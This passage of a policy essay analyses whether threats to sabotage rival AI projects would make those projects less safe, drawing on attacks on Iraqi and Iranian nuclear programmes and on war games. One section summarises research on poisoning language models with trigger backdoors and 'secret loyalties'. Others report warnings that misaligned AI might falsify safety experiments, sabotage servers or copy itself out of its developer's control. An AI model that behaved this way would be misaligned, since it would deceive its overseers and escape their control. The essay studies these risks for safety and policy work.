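A developer might spend $90 million on making its system more capable and $10 million on making it safe, then have to find $20 million for protection. If it cuts both budgets by a fifth, the system arrives later with about the same amount of safety work done, and *h* is close to zero. If it takes all the money from capability work, safety's share of the research budget rises from a tenth to an eighth, and the system may be safer than before. But if it takes $5 million from safety and $15 million from capability work, safety's share falls to a sixteenth.

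The last of these outcomes is the most worrying, because a developer that fears its rivals will probably protect the work that keeps it ahead. Nobody has published budgets from a threatened AI project that would confirm this. The nearest evidence is that large tests use a lot of computing power, and the testers who spoke to Axios were already short of it. A developer that had lost chips in an attack, or spread them across many small sites, would have even less computing power to lend testers.

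Staff may be harder to replace than money. The engineers who can keep foreign hackers out of a data centre are often the people a developer needs to watch its own AI systems. Clymer and colleagues think that protection against the most capable attackers would take years and go far beyond what leading laboratories do now. They also say developers should thoroughly understand how their systems were trained and tested, even after AI has taken over much of the work. That understanding is harder to maintain if a project splits its staff into teams that don't share information, as a defence against spies, because fewer people can see how the parts fit together.

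Protection against sabotage also takes time, effort and money, which Delaney notes could give China a chance to catch up with the United States. In some race models, a leader whose advantage is shrinking takes fewer precautions.

### Building on damaged work

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish attacks that make a model less capable from attacks that give it hidden behaviour. Developers can usually detect the first kind by testing the model and comparing it with earlier saved copies. Such an attack wastes the developer's time but is unlikely to leave it with a dangerous system that looks safe.

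Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. An attacker can train a model to misbehave only when it meets a certain trigger, or only when it meets two triggers at once, one of which never occurs in a laboratory. Research cited by Banerjee and Aarne found that as few as 250 malicious documents are enough to plant such a backdoor. In another experiment, researchers told an AI system exactly how an attack worked and what the corrupted behaviour looked like, and it still failed to filter out the poisoned training examples. In a third, a model learnt both a trigger and the response to it, although neither appeared in its training data. Developers who noticed something odd about such a model could search the data without finding the cause.

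The greatest long-term worry raised in the paper is a model that schemes on an attacker's behalf in many kinds of situations, without needing a trigger. The paper calls this a secret loyalty and suggests that current models lack the ability but future ones may have it. Such a model would be misaligned by definition, because it would pursue goals its developers did not intend. The attacker might not control it either. Anyone who plants poisoned text on the public internet cannot know whether it will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect, so an attempt to create an obedient spy could produce a system that obeys nobody.

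Foreign sabotage could also disguise faults it didn't cause. Clymer and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems might falsify safety experiments, insert bugs into code or tamper with their developer's servers, much as the Stuxnet worm hid its code from Iranian scientists. A state's hackers might do the same things. A developer that expects sabotage may therefore blame it for strange results and spend months looking for an intruder when its own AI system caused them. Neither paper draws this inference, but it links a threat to a loss of control more directly than any other argument in the debate.

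Going back to an earlier copy of the model helps only if the developer knows when the damage began. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an AI coding assistant that a company finds to be corrupt nine months after its release. By then, nobody can trust any of the software it has written. A developer that was also afraid of losing a race might carry on.

Attacks of this kind have happened on a small scale. In 2025 a lone security researcher placed malicious text in public collections of code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. But Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to try to make models less capable at present, because AI is not yet essential to weapons and the United States and China are not in an urgent race. They expect this to change if AI becomes central to military power. They leave out attacks that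 plant bugs in training software to slow development, although they call these "quite plausible" in an arms race. MAIM's advocates have this kind of covert interference in mind for the early stages of a dispute.

How much sabotage endangers the rival's system depends on the method. Cutting off a data centre's electricity or destroying its chips delays the project without hiding anything inside the model, but secret changes to data and software can leave lasting faults. Covert interference is among the least escalatory forms of sabotage, so the methods least likely to start a war may be among those that make the rival's system most unsafe.

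Delaney thinks a false claim of sabotage might be enough to make the United States distrust its own models. Such a claim could even do some good, because a developer with enough time might examine its system more closely and find other faults. But a developer in a hurry might dismiss the claim as a bluff.

### Whether threats steer rivals towards safer methods

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that threatening to sabotage an intelligence recursion would make a rival's work safer, because a rival that wanted to avoid sabotage would keep human researchers in charge. They say that most leading AI companies plan a recursion, citing remarks by Dario Amodei and by Sam Altman of OpenAI, so there would be many projects for the threat to influence.

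A threat of sabotage encourages careful work only if the developer expects rivals to treat careful work differently from a recursion, in which AI improves itself. Suppose the developer could finish in three years with humans in charge or in one year through a recursion, and an attack would end the project. If rivals attack only recursions, with a 10 per cent chance each month, the careful method always succeeds and the recursion succeeds 28 per cent of the time. The threat then gives the developer a reason to choose the careful method, as its advocates hope.

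If the developer cannot tell what would provoke an attack, and puts the chance at 3 per cent a month whatever it does, careful work would succeed 33 per cent of the time and a recursion 69 per cent. Careful work does worse because it takes three times as long, which gives the attacker more chances. It is the better choice only if its monthly chance of attack is less than roughly a third of the recursion's. If the recursion's chance is 10 per cent, the chance for careful work must be below about 3.5 per cent. If the developer could hide the recursion well enough to halve its risk of attack, that limit would fall to about 1.7 per cent.

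A vague threat does not change the mind of a developer that was going to attempt a recursion anyway, but it does not make that developer's work more dangerous in this respect either. The harm falls on developers that would have worked carefully without the threat. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about what most companies intend, there may be few such developers.

Careful projects could be more exposed than reckless ones. Enormous training runs need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. But Barnett and Scher point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that foreign governments might get little warning if dangerous abilities required only a small amount of further training on an existing model. Recursive self-improvement on the scale that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, with a huge number of AIs doing AI research, would also need a great deal of computing power, but from outside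 it could look like a data centre serving ordinary customers.

A company could also come to depend on AI agents gradually, without noticing. Clymer and colleagues place one of their warning thresholds at the point where a laboratory would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Fear of spies might bring a company to that point sooner. Zvi expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI does more of the work and the checking, which would give a worried developer one more reason to hand its research over to AI systems.

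Hendrycks and Khoja would clear up the vagueness through talks and, if those failed, through early sabotage meant as a message. Talks could make clear which activities would provoke sabotage. Sabotage without talks would do this poorly, because a developer whose computers fail mysteriously may not know which of its activities provoked the attack, or even that anyone attacked it. Above all, the developer needs to know that careful work will be left alone. In Schelling's model, this means that *a*, the readiness to punish a target that has complied, must be close to zero, and the target must believe that it is.

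### Leaving projects open or closing them off

MAIM's advocates advise against provocative hardening, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily fortified race would lead to panic. This advice also matters for safety. A state that followed it would spend much less on hiding and protecting its project, leaving more money for research. Outside testers could still visit, and rivals could still see enough to raise concerns.

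Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation against any attack, harden its data centres, and make it hard for an enemy to know how far its AI had progressed or where to strike. They call this risky, but say it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory and is not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks firm agreement on red lines and escalation ladders. They do not firmly recommend either course.

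Under their alternative, an American developer protected by strong defences and a credible promise of retaliation would have less reason to rush, and intruders would find it harder to corrupt its models. But it would pay more for protection, and secrecy about its progress would keep out foreign observers and perhaps independent testers. A government could instead protect its data centres openly and let outsiders test the models inside them, which would preserve most of the reduction in pressure to rush and avoid some of the loss of outside scrutiny.

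The advice to stay open is hardest to follow when a state does not know what would provoke an attack. A government can leave its projects exposed if it is sure they are safe from attack. If it is unsure, it will want to protect them as a precaution, but may fear that its rival will treat the protection itself as an escalation. The best way to avoid an attack would then be to harden the projects secretly, which is the worst outcome for AI safety. If the government also believes that its rival would use any delay to prepare an attack, it will want to finish the defences quickly. The advice therefore depends on agreed rules about which defences are acceptable.

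### Security that also makes a system safer

Some security measures against rivals also protect against the AI system itself. Clymer and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop well-funded hackers from stealing a model and to stop the model from copying itself out. They compare escaped systems that keep improving themselves to "ticking time bombs", which might become extremely dangerous only after months or years. Banerjee and Aarne also include misaligned AI agents among the attackers a developer must guard against, because such an agent might interfere with its successor's training.

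The benefit varies with the kind of protection:

| Protection | Use against foreign sabotage | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter | Keeps out spies and records what they do | Makes it harder for an AI system to escape or to tamper with its successor |
| Checks on where training data came from | Catches some poisoned data | Makes faults easier to trace |
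| Bunkers and scattered sites | Helps the project survive an attack | No clear benefit, and makes inspection and emergency shutdown harder |
| Secrecy about the project's existence | Makes it harder to find | Keeps out testers and warnings |

A threat that led developers to adopt the measures in the first two rows could make *h* negative without steering anyone away from a recursion. Laboratories have good reasons to adopt these measures anyway, so the threat's effect includes only the improvements it brings forward. Those improvements may be considerable, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax".

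This argument holds up better than most when a threat is vague, because a developer can see the point of keeping intruders out without knowing what would provoke an attack. Time is a bigger difficulty. Clymer and colleagues say that most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of preparation, and a developer that expects an attack within months can keep quiet about its project much sooner than it can rebuild its computer systems. Good security also makes the project harder for rival states to observe, so the measures that do most to keep an AI system from escaping may weaken MAIM.

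### Fear of losing control

A state may be careful for its own sake, because a superintelligence that escaped would threaten its makers too. The developer in the earlier example gave up testing when the chance of an attack passed 2.2 per cent a month. That example assumed it considered a disaster no worse than losing the project, which is hard to believe of anyone who takes loss of control seriously. If it considers a disaster as bad as success is good, it keeps testing until the chance of an attack reaches about 6.5 per cent a month. If it considers a disaster more than about 2.3 times as bad as success is good, it will never release the system untested, however strong the threat.

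This reply works whether or not the developer knows what would provoke an attack, because the attacker is not the source of the fear. It is weaker if the developer dreads its rival's victory. Suppose the developer thinks that losing the project, and so the race, would be as bad as success would be good, and that a disaster would be three times as bad as that loss. It will now skip the tests once the chance of an attack exceeds about 6.5 per cent a month. A threat is therefore less likely to make a developer careless if the threatening state can show that it does not intend to win the race itself.

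Delaney suggests another way fear of AI might help. American leaders who slowed down because of Chinese threats would look weak at home, but they could say they were acting on their own worries about safety. The more seriously the public took those worries, the easier it would be for the leaders to back down without humiliation, and the less reason they would have to continue in secret.

Governments may not be afraid enough for this to matter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that even if the United States and China could promise not to dominate each other, both might rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons. Barnett and Scher think such a rush would be safer than an arms race but could still end in catastrophe.

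### What a measurement would need

To put a number on *h*, researchers would have to compare threatened projects with similar projects that nobody had threatened. Commercial competition already shortens testing, so a simple comparison of testing times before and after a threat would blame the threat for too much. Researchers would need to know:

- how much testing developers drop because of the threat, and how many more serious faults then go undetected
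- how many more projects go into hiding, and how often outsiders find dangerous faults that a project's own staff have missed
- how much of the money, staff and computing power for protection comes out of safety work
- how often developers fail to find faults that someone has planted deliberately
- how many developers choose safer methods or better security because of the threat

Researchers could start studying planted faults now. Banerjee and Aarne recommend American government exercises in which private security companies would try to poison leading AI models. If developers had to look for the damage without knowing what it was, the share they missed would give a first estimate of how dangerous secret sabotage is. Comparing what inside and outside testers find in the same model would give some idea of how much secrecy hinders the search for faults.

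Small effects could add up. If rushing, hiding, spending on protection and working with damaged models each made the system 10 per cent more dangerous, and the effects multiplied, *h* would be about 46 per cent. The threat would then have to cut the rival's chance of finishing by about 32 per cent to break even. If the threat also steered the rival towards methods that were a quarter less dangerous, *h* would fall to about 10 per cent, and a cut of about 9 per cent would be enough.

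Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the loss of safety, either as a whole or for any one of these effects. The closest substitute is a table in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It rates the risk of losing control as "Mid" in a world of sabotage threats, "High" in both an American race to superintelligence and a world where governments mostly leave AI companies alone, and "Low" under an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they combine the benefit of slower development with any loss of safety, so nobody can work out *h* from them.

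## What attacks on nuclear programmes and war games show

No government is known to have sabotaged a superintelligence project, so the closest evidence of how a target would respond comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Three useful cases are Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Stuxnet worm in Iran, and the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025.

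### Iraq after Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France and began building it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Such a reactor can produce plutonium for a bomb. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, would have visited it. French technicians also worked at the site.

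In 1979 saboteurs blew up reactor parts awaiting shipment to Iraq from a French port, and in 1980 an Egyptian physicist who worked for the Iraqi programme was murdered in Paris. Many people suspected Israel. Iraq continued the programme despite these covert attacks, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had run.

After bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, Israel's government said it had stopped Iraq from building a bomb within a few years. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's leaders had wanted the option of a bomb but had no organised weapons programme before the attack, and that the reactor was poorly suited to their purpose. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.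 He freed a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to work on it.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have accused Hamza of exaggerating his own role, so these numbers are weak evidence, but nobody seriously disputes that the programme grew a great deal. It also became harder to see. During the 1980s IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared parts of Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked secretly elsewhere in the complex. Inspectors learnt the extent of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

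Braut-Hegghammer describes the effect of the attack as mixed because it closed the plutonium route but created the determination to pursue enrichment, which was slower and harder. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. The war with Iran, which had begun in 1980, was another reason for this, and Iraq might have started a weapons programme without the bombing.

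The size and even the sign of *d* may depend on the length of the period measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bombing cuts a country's chance of building a weapon within five years from 20 to 5 per cent, but raises its chance within fifteen years from 30 to 50 per cent. Then *d* is 0.75 over five years and about −0.67 over fifteen, so an attacker that counted only the first five years would judge the bombing a success.

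### Stuxnet

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tubes that spin gas at very high speed. The Stuxnet computer worm changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, while the plant's operators saw normal readings. Journalists have traced the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service.

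American officials told the *New York Times* that the Stuxnet operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), compared such claims with the IAEA's inspection reports and found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She judged the 2009 version of the worm neither very effective nor well timed, and thought it may even have helped Iran on balance, partly because it exposed weaknesses that Iranian engineers could repair.

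A delay of two years is hard to believe, because the IAEA's figures show Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rising during and after the damage. The stock, weighed as gas, grew from about 1,760 kilograms at the end of October 2009 to about 2,065 at the end of January 2010, or roughly 100 kilograms a month. Over the next nine months it grew to about 3,180 kilograms, or roughly 124 a month.

Iran's enrichment output might have risen faster without Stuxnet, so growth alone does not prove that the worm had no effect. If Iran lost 1,000 of its 9,000 centrifuges for a year, the direct loss was about six weeks of output, or about three months if all the lost machines were among the roughly 4,000 enriching uranium at the time. A two-year delay would require that Iranian engineers were confused about the cause for a long time, or held back on expansion because of it. Both are possible, but neither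 appears in the inspection reports.

Inspectors kept their access to Natanz throughout the sabotage, and Iran did not back down. In February 2010 it began enriching some uranium to almost 20 per cent, a large step towards the roughly 90 per cent that a weapon needs. This was probably not a response to the Stuxnet worm, which outsiders identified only that summer. Secrecy also limits sabotage's value as a warning, because Iran could not have taken the breakdowns as a threat if it thought its centrifuges were simply faulty.

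### Iran since June 2025

Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Saboteurs then became more active. An explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, assassins killed the senior nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh that November, and another explosion cut power at Natanz in April 2021.

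Iran responded to each of these attacks within days or months. It began moving centrifuge assembly underground. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, its parliament passed a law requiring 20 per cent enrichment and an end to the additional inspections Iran had accepted under the agreement. Within a week of the power cut, Iran started enriching to 60 per cent for the first time, and its president, Hassan Rouhani, called this an answer to the attack. Sabotage influenced the timing of these steps but does not explain all of them, because Iran also wanted bargaining power over sanctions.

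The IAEA estimated that, as of 13 June 2025, Iran held about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked that day, hitting nuclear sites and killing more than a dozen scientists. On 22 June American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and at Fordow, which lies under a mountain, and missiles hit a third site, at Isfahan.

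Officials disagreed widely about the result:

| Source of the estimate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| President Trump | The sites were "obliterated" |
| Leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A delay of a few months |
| Pentagon spokesman, July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Iran could enrich some uranium again within months |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Rebuilding a large industrial plant could take years. Finishing a single bomb might take much less time if the uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived, because most of the enrichment work has already been done and a small hidden plant could do the rest.

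Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and the inspectors left. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September to resume inspections, but UN sanctions returned later that month. In November Iran cancelled the deal after the IAEA's governing board demanded access. By then the agency had gone five months without checking the stock of highly enriched uranium. Satellite images showed continued digging at a deep underground site near Natanz.

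Iran did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its foreign minister said in November 2025 that the country was not enriching any uranium because the attacks had damaged its plants. The strikes had also ended the inspections that could have confirmed his claim. If the claim was true, the strikes had completely stopped the programme's most visible activity for at least five months, far more than Stuxnet achieved.

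By March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again. The 2025 estimates predate that war, and nobody can now find out how long the June 2025 strikes alone would have delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

Defenders of sabotage can point out that, after decades of threats, sanctions and attacks, Iran had still not built a bomb when the strikes began. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that MAIM delay dangerous development for some years. By that standard the campaign against Iran looks fairly successful, although the attackers had to keep attacking, and by 2025 the programme was much closer to a weapon than when Stuxnet damaged it.

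### Attacks on other programmes

Three cases are too few to show what usually happens. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from the 1940s onwards in which states attacked another country's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found that a state was more likely to do so if it had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The risk of conventional military retaliation did little to deter attackers.

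All three conditions arguably describe how the United States sees China. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets without nuclear weapons, so their findings are weak evidence of whether one nuclear power would attack another's data centres.

In a second paper, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann found that some attacks delayed the target's nuclear programme and others made little difference. Attacks succeed more easily when the programme depends on one site that the target cannot replace. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building had ever been a reactor, cleared the site, let inspectors visit once and then refused further access. There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor.

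Syria is the best example of a country giving up its nuclear programme after an attack. It had few scientists and no second route to a bomb, and it lost much of its territory in a civil war that began four years later. Iraq had money and trained people, and it tried another route to a bomb after it was attacked. The United States and China have far more money and trained people than Iraq did, so Iraq is the better guide to how a leading AI power would respond.

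### Threats without attacks

The evidence so far is about attacks, which tend to happen when threats have already failed. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) points out that the most successful deterrent threats leave no evidence. A government that dropped a nuclear project for fear of being bombed would probably never say so. A list of attacks therefore makes threats look less effective than they are.

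A few cases give some idea of what threats do by themselves.

In 2003 Iran halted its organised work on designing a weapon, according to a 2007 American intelligence estimate, which credited international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of Iran's secret sites. American troops had also just invaded neighbouring Iraq. In October 2003 Iran also agreed to suspend uranium enrichment, which has civilian uses too, but it kept the technology and started enriching again in early 2006. It had set aside the most provocative part of its programme while keeping the part it could defend in public. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a similar result when they suggest threatening an intelligence recursion specifically.

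In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, set an explicit red line, telling the UN General Assembly that Iran must not collect enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent for one bomb. Iran kept its stock below that amount for the following year, partly by turning some of it into reactor fuel. It also installed thousands more centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to cross the line later. The threat changed what Iran did with its uranium but did not slow the growth of its enrichment capacity. An AI developer could similarly hold its systems just short of full autonomy while buying more chips.

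China's response to the threat of attack supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that protection uses up resources. In the 1960s its leaders feared attack by the United States and then by the Soviet Union, whose diplomats hinted in 1969 at strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. China began building a plutonium reactor inside a mountain near Fuling, where tens of thousands of soldiers dug the tunnels. It abandoned the plant in 1984, before it had produced anything, though it was able to continue building weapons at other sites.

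Iraq is the clearest case of a threat making a country rush to build a bomb. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and faced the prospect of war, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and make a single bomb within months. Bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work. Because Iraq expected an attack, it chose a faster method that it would probably have avoided otherwise, since returning inspectors would have discovered that it had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

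Pressure steered Iran away from one kind of work in 2003, but it drove China underground and made Iraq hurry. The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether the target still had something worthwhile to do within the permitted limits. Iran could still expect to enrich uranium openly one day, whereas by late 1990 Iraq had little reason to think that nuclear restraint would prevent a war over Kuwait.

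### What war games add

War games let researchers watch people respond to threats that nobody has yet made. RAND, whose analysts have also criticised MAIM, built one for almost exactly this question. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces the game, Breakwater, in which the United States and China race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Either side may try to secure a lead, or deny the other one, by attacking parts of its rival's AI industry with military force, cyberattacks or other means that go beyond normal peacetime conduct.

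The designers want to know when competitors would take such preventive action, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. Breakwater is therefore useful as a source of ideas to test, but it can't be used to estimate how likely either country is to attack. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier, broader game about how national leaders make decisions while AGI spreads through their societies.

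Abecassis's evidence in the MIRI essay comes from two other tabletop exercises, "Superintelligence Rising" and "AI 2027". In both, the American and Chinese players commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. The result was fairly stable, with both sides continuing at a reduced speed. Abecassis had never seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or physical strikes halted AI development.

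He calls this a limited sample, and he does not say how many games he saw or what their players knew about the safety of the systems they were building. The number matters because a small sample can miss a fairly common outcome. If sabotage stopped a project in a quarter of all games, someone who watched ten would still have about a 6 per cent chance of never seeing it happen, and someone who watched five would have about a 24 per cent chance. The games are also not independent, because the same organisers tend to run them and decide how much damage each attack does. If the organisers' rules allow sabotage only to delay a project, no game will show it stopping one.

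Players may also act differently from real leaders. One participant in such an exercise thought the Chinese side had been less bold than it could have been, and wanted to see it push early for an agreement. If real Chinese leaders would be bolder, the game is a poor guide to their threats.

Intelligence Rising, a different game with a similar name and a longer record, has players represent AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Its developers drew their conclusions from 43 games, a much larger sample than most, through structured interviews with the three senior facilitators. The findings therefore rest on what three people remembered and considered important.

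Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a war game whose developers say that players who see their government falling behind sometimes resort to military action to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers have become more concerned about this over time. They also found that the companies in the game usually end up racing each other, and that these companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority internally.

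This is the closest any of these games comes to evidence on *h*. Players cut safety when they were racing, even though they faced no real commercial pressure. But competition between companies caused this, so the result does not show that a threat of sabotage would make them cut safety further. To find out, the organisers would have to run the same game with and without a threat of sabotage and record how much each team spent on safety.

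Even then, a game can show only whether players choose haste, which is half of what goes into *h*. The other half is how much more often a rushed system goes wrong, and in a game that depends on a rule, a roll of the dice or another player's decision. Players who learn that skipping tests means a 10 per cent chance of disaster will behave differently from players who learn that it means 60 per cent, and nobody knows which number is closer to the truth.

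RAND has also studied how a victim might respond. In its *Infinite Potential* games on "societal warfare", players acted as American policymakers in a scenario where China exploited public anger about AI and jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran seven of these two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. The attacks were scripted, so the games are not evidence of how likely such attacks are.

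The players struggled to work out in time who was responsible, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. They also doubted that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. A government that cannot identify its attacker does not know whose demands to meet or whom to negotiate with, even if, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, sabotage delays a project just as much when nobody knows who did it.

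RAND's recommendations from these games include more government insight into advanced AI development, partnerships with AI companies before a crisis, and new ways to retaliate. RAND also recommends that the companies make credible safety commitments, on the grounds that an adversary would exploit public distrust. None of the main recommendations is to slow AI development. If officials responded to a real attack this way, the attack would leave the AI programme more closely guarded and with more state involvement, much as the bombing of Osirak did to Iraq's nuclear programme.

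*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) studies the race to AGI with mathematics instead of role play. Root works out the most likely actions and payoffs in several versions of the game. When he extends the model to include existential and other severe risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, cooperation becomes possible. This result depends on his assumptions about payoffs and is not evidence of how real officials would weigh them.

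### Attacks on data centres so far

The clearest example of an attack on data centres is Iran's strike on Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026, during a war with the United States. The sites provided cloud services to businesses and governments across the region and are not known to have housed a leading AI project, so AI development does not appear to have been the target.

The attack does show that data centres have become ordinary wartime targets, which could make the purpose of future strikes harder to judge. If China struck American data centres during a war over Taiwan, Washington might not know whether China meant to stop recursive AI self-improvement or just to disrupt American logistics, and each would call for a different response.

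Public proposals to attack AI projects have so far come mainly from analysts. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that countries should agree to halt advanced AI and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has since written that the United States should in some circumstances consider striking the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, perhaps before China has finished it. He added that officials would need to work out which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

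These proposals are not state policy, but a foreign government might not be sure of that. As Schelling pointed out, a threat can exist without anyone deciding to make it. A Chinese official who reads an American think tank's advice about bombing Chinese data centres has some reason to protect them, whatever Washington intends.

Abecassis asked in April 2025 why nobody was yet using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He suggested that researchers study what would make the American and Chinese governments start. Perhaps neither government believes that superintelligence is close, or each may already be sabotaging the other's AI projects in secret. The public did not learn of the Stuxnet attack for about a year, so the lack of a known case does not rule out a hidden one.

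### What carries over to AI

Secrecy is the response most likely to carry over to AI. Iraq, Iran, Syria and China all hid or buried more of their work after an attack or a threat, or let inspectors see less of it. These countries differed in size, wealth and type of government, which makes it more likely that an AI power would do the same. Iraq, Iran and Syria hid a great deal even though the IAEA had the right to inspect their nuclear sites. AI projects have no comparable inspectors, so a developer that hid its work would break fewer obligations.

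The 1981 attack on Osirak turned Iraq's half-hearted nuclear programme into a priority for the state. Most advanced AI projects belong to private companies that want customers and have to answer to courts and journalists. Sabotage might similarly persuade a government to take over such a project and run it as a weapons programme. A takeover could slow the project by cutting off investors and foreign talent, or it could give the project nearly unlimited money and remove most of the people who might object to a dangerous decision.

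Estimates of how long an attack delays a nuclear programme apply less well to AI projects. Nuclear progress is easier to observe than AI progress because inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges. Even with years of such data, estimates of the delay from the June 2025 strikes on Iran ranged from a few months to two years. A state that sabotaged an AI project would have to judge the damage from hints about research results and chip deliveries, and might attack again because it could not tell that the first attack had worked.

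A country cannot build a nuclear weapon without several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and it cannot copy either. A developer can copy a trained AI model onto ordinary storage devices in hours and carry it to another country. Bombing an enrichment plant can therefore set back a whole weapons programme, while bombing a data centre after training has finished would leave copies of the model stored elsewhere intact. Before training, the two kinds of project are more alike, because both need large, expensive plants with scarce parts.

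Nuclear history provides the least evidence about *h*, though haste has caused nuclear accidents. In the 1950s British leaders wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could stop them, so engineers pushed the Windscale reactors in north-west England beyond what they were designed to do. In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire and released radioactive iodine, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of countryside.

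The deadline at Windscale came from a possible agreement, not a threat of attack, but a sabotage threat might create similar pressure. The damage was serious but limited to one region. A rushed bomb programme may poison its own workers and neighbours, but a badly made bomb will usually just fail to explode. A badly made superintelligence might work extremely well at something its makers never intended. Governments that attacked nuclear programmes could ignore whether they were making the target careless, because the target's own people would bear most of the harm. A government that sabotages a superintelligence project would share that harm, and none of these cases shows how large it would be.

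## Mistaken attacks, war and the alternatives to threats

A government that threatens sabotage may also misread the evidence and attack a harmless project, overlook a dangerous one, or start a war that neither side wants. In the formula, *w* is the extra chance of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe.

### Why AI progress is hard to see from abroad

MAIM's advocates want governments to watch one another's computing power, chips and data centres. Writing in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why this could fail:

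- Hardware is a poor measure of progress, because new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data matter too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with far less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.
- Progress may come in spurts. A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a foreign agency understood what had happened.
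- The work is spread over many places. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, and allied countries have more. AI-assisted inspections might one day cope with this, but the tools for them do not exist yet.
- Spying can itself provoke a rival. An agent who finds out how far a project has got can also steal its research, so the victim cannot tell monitoring from theft.

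Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to make its projects look less advanced than they are. Under MAIM this would be a sensible way to avoid sabotage. But a government that discovered the trick would stop believing any reassuring evidence, even if it was true.

He thinks China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese counterintelligence works under far fewer legal limits. Leading Chinese companies do publish many of their models, which helps American analysts. The model of missile strikes suggested that the United States could destroy Chinese data centres much more easily than China could destroy American ones. If he is right, the country better able to attack would also be more likely to misjudge its target, which is awkward for MAIM.

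A government can misjudge a rival's AI progress in two ways, and Arnold gives an example of each. In the false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

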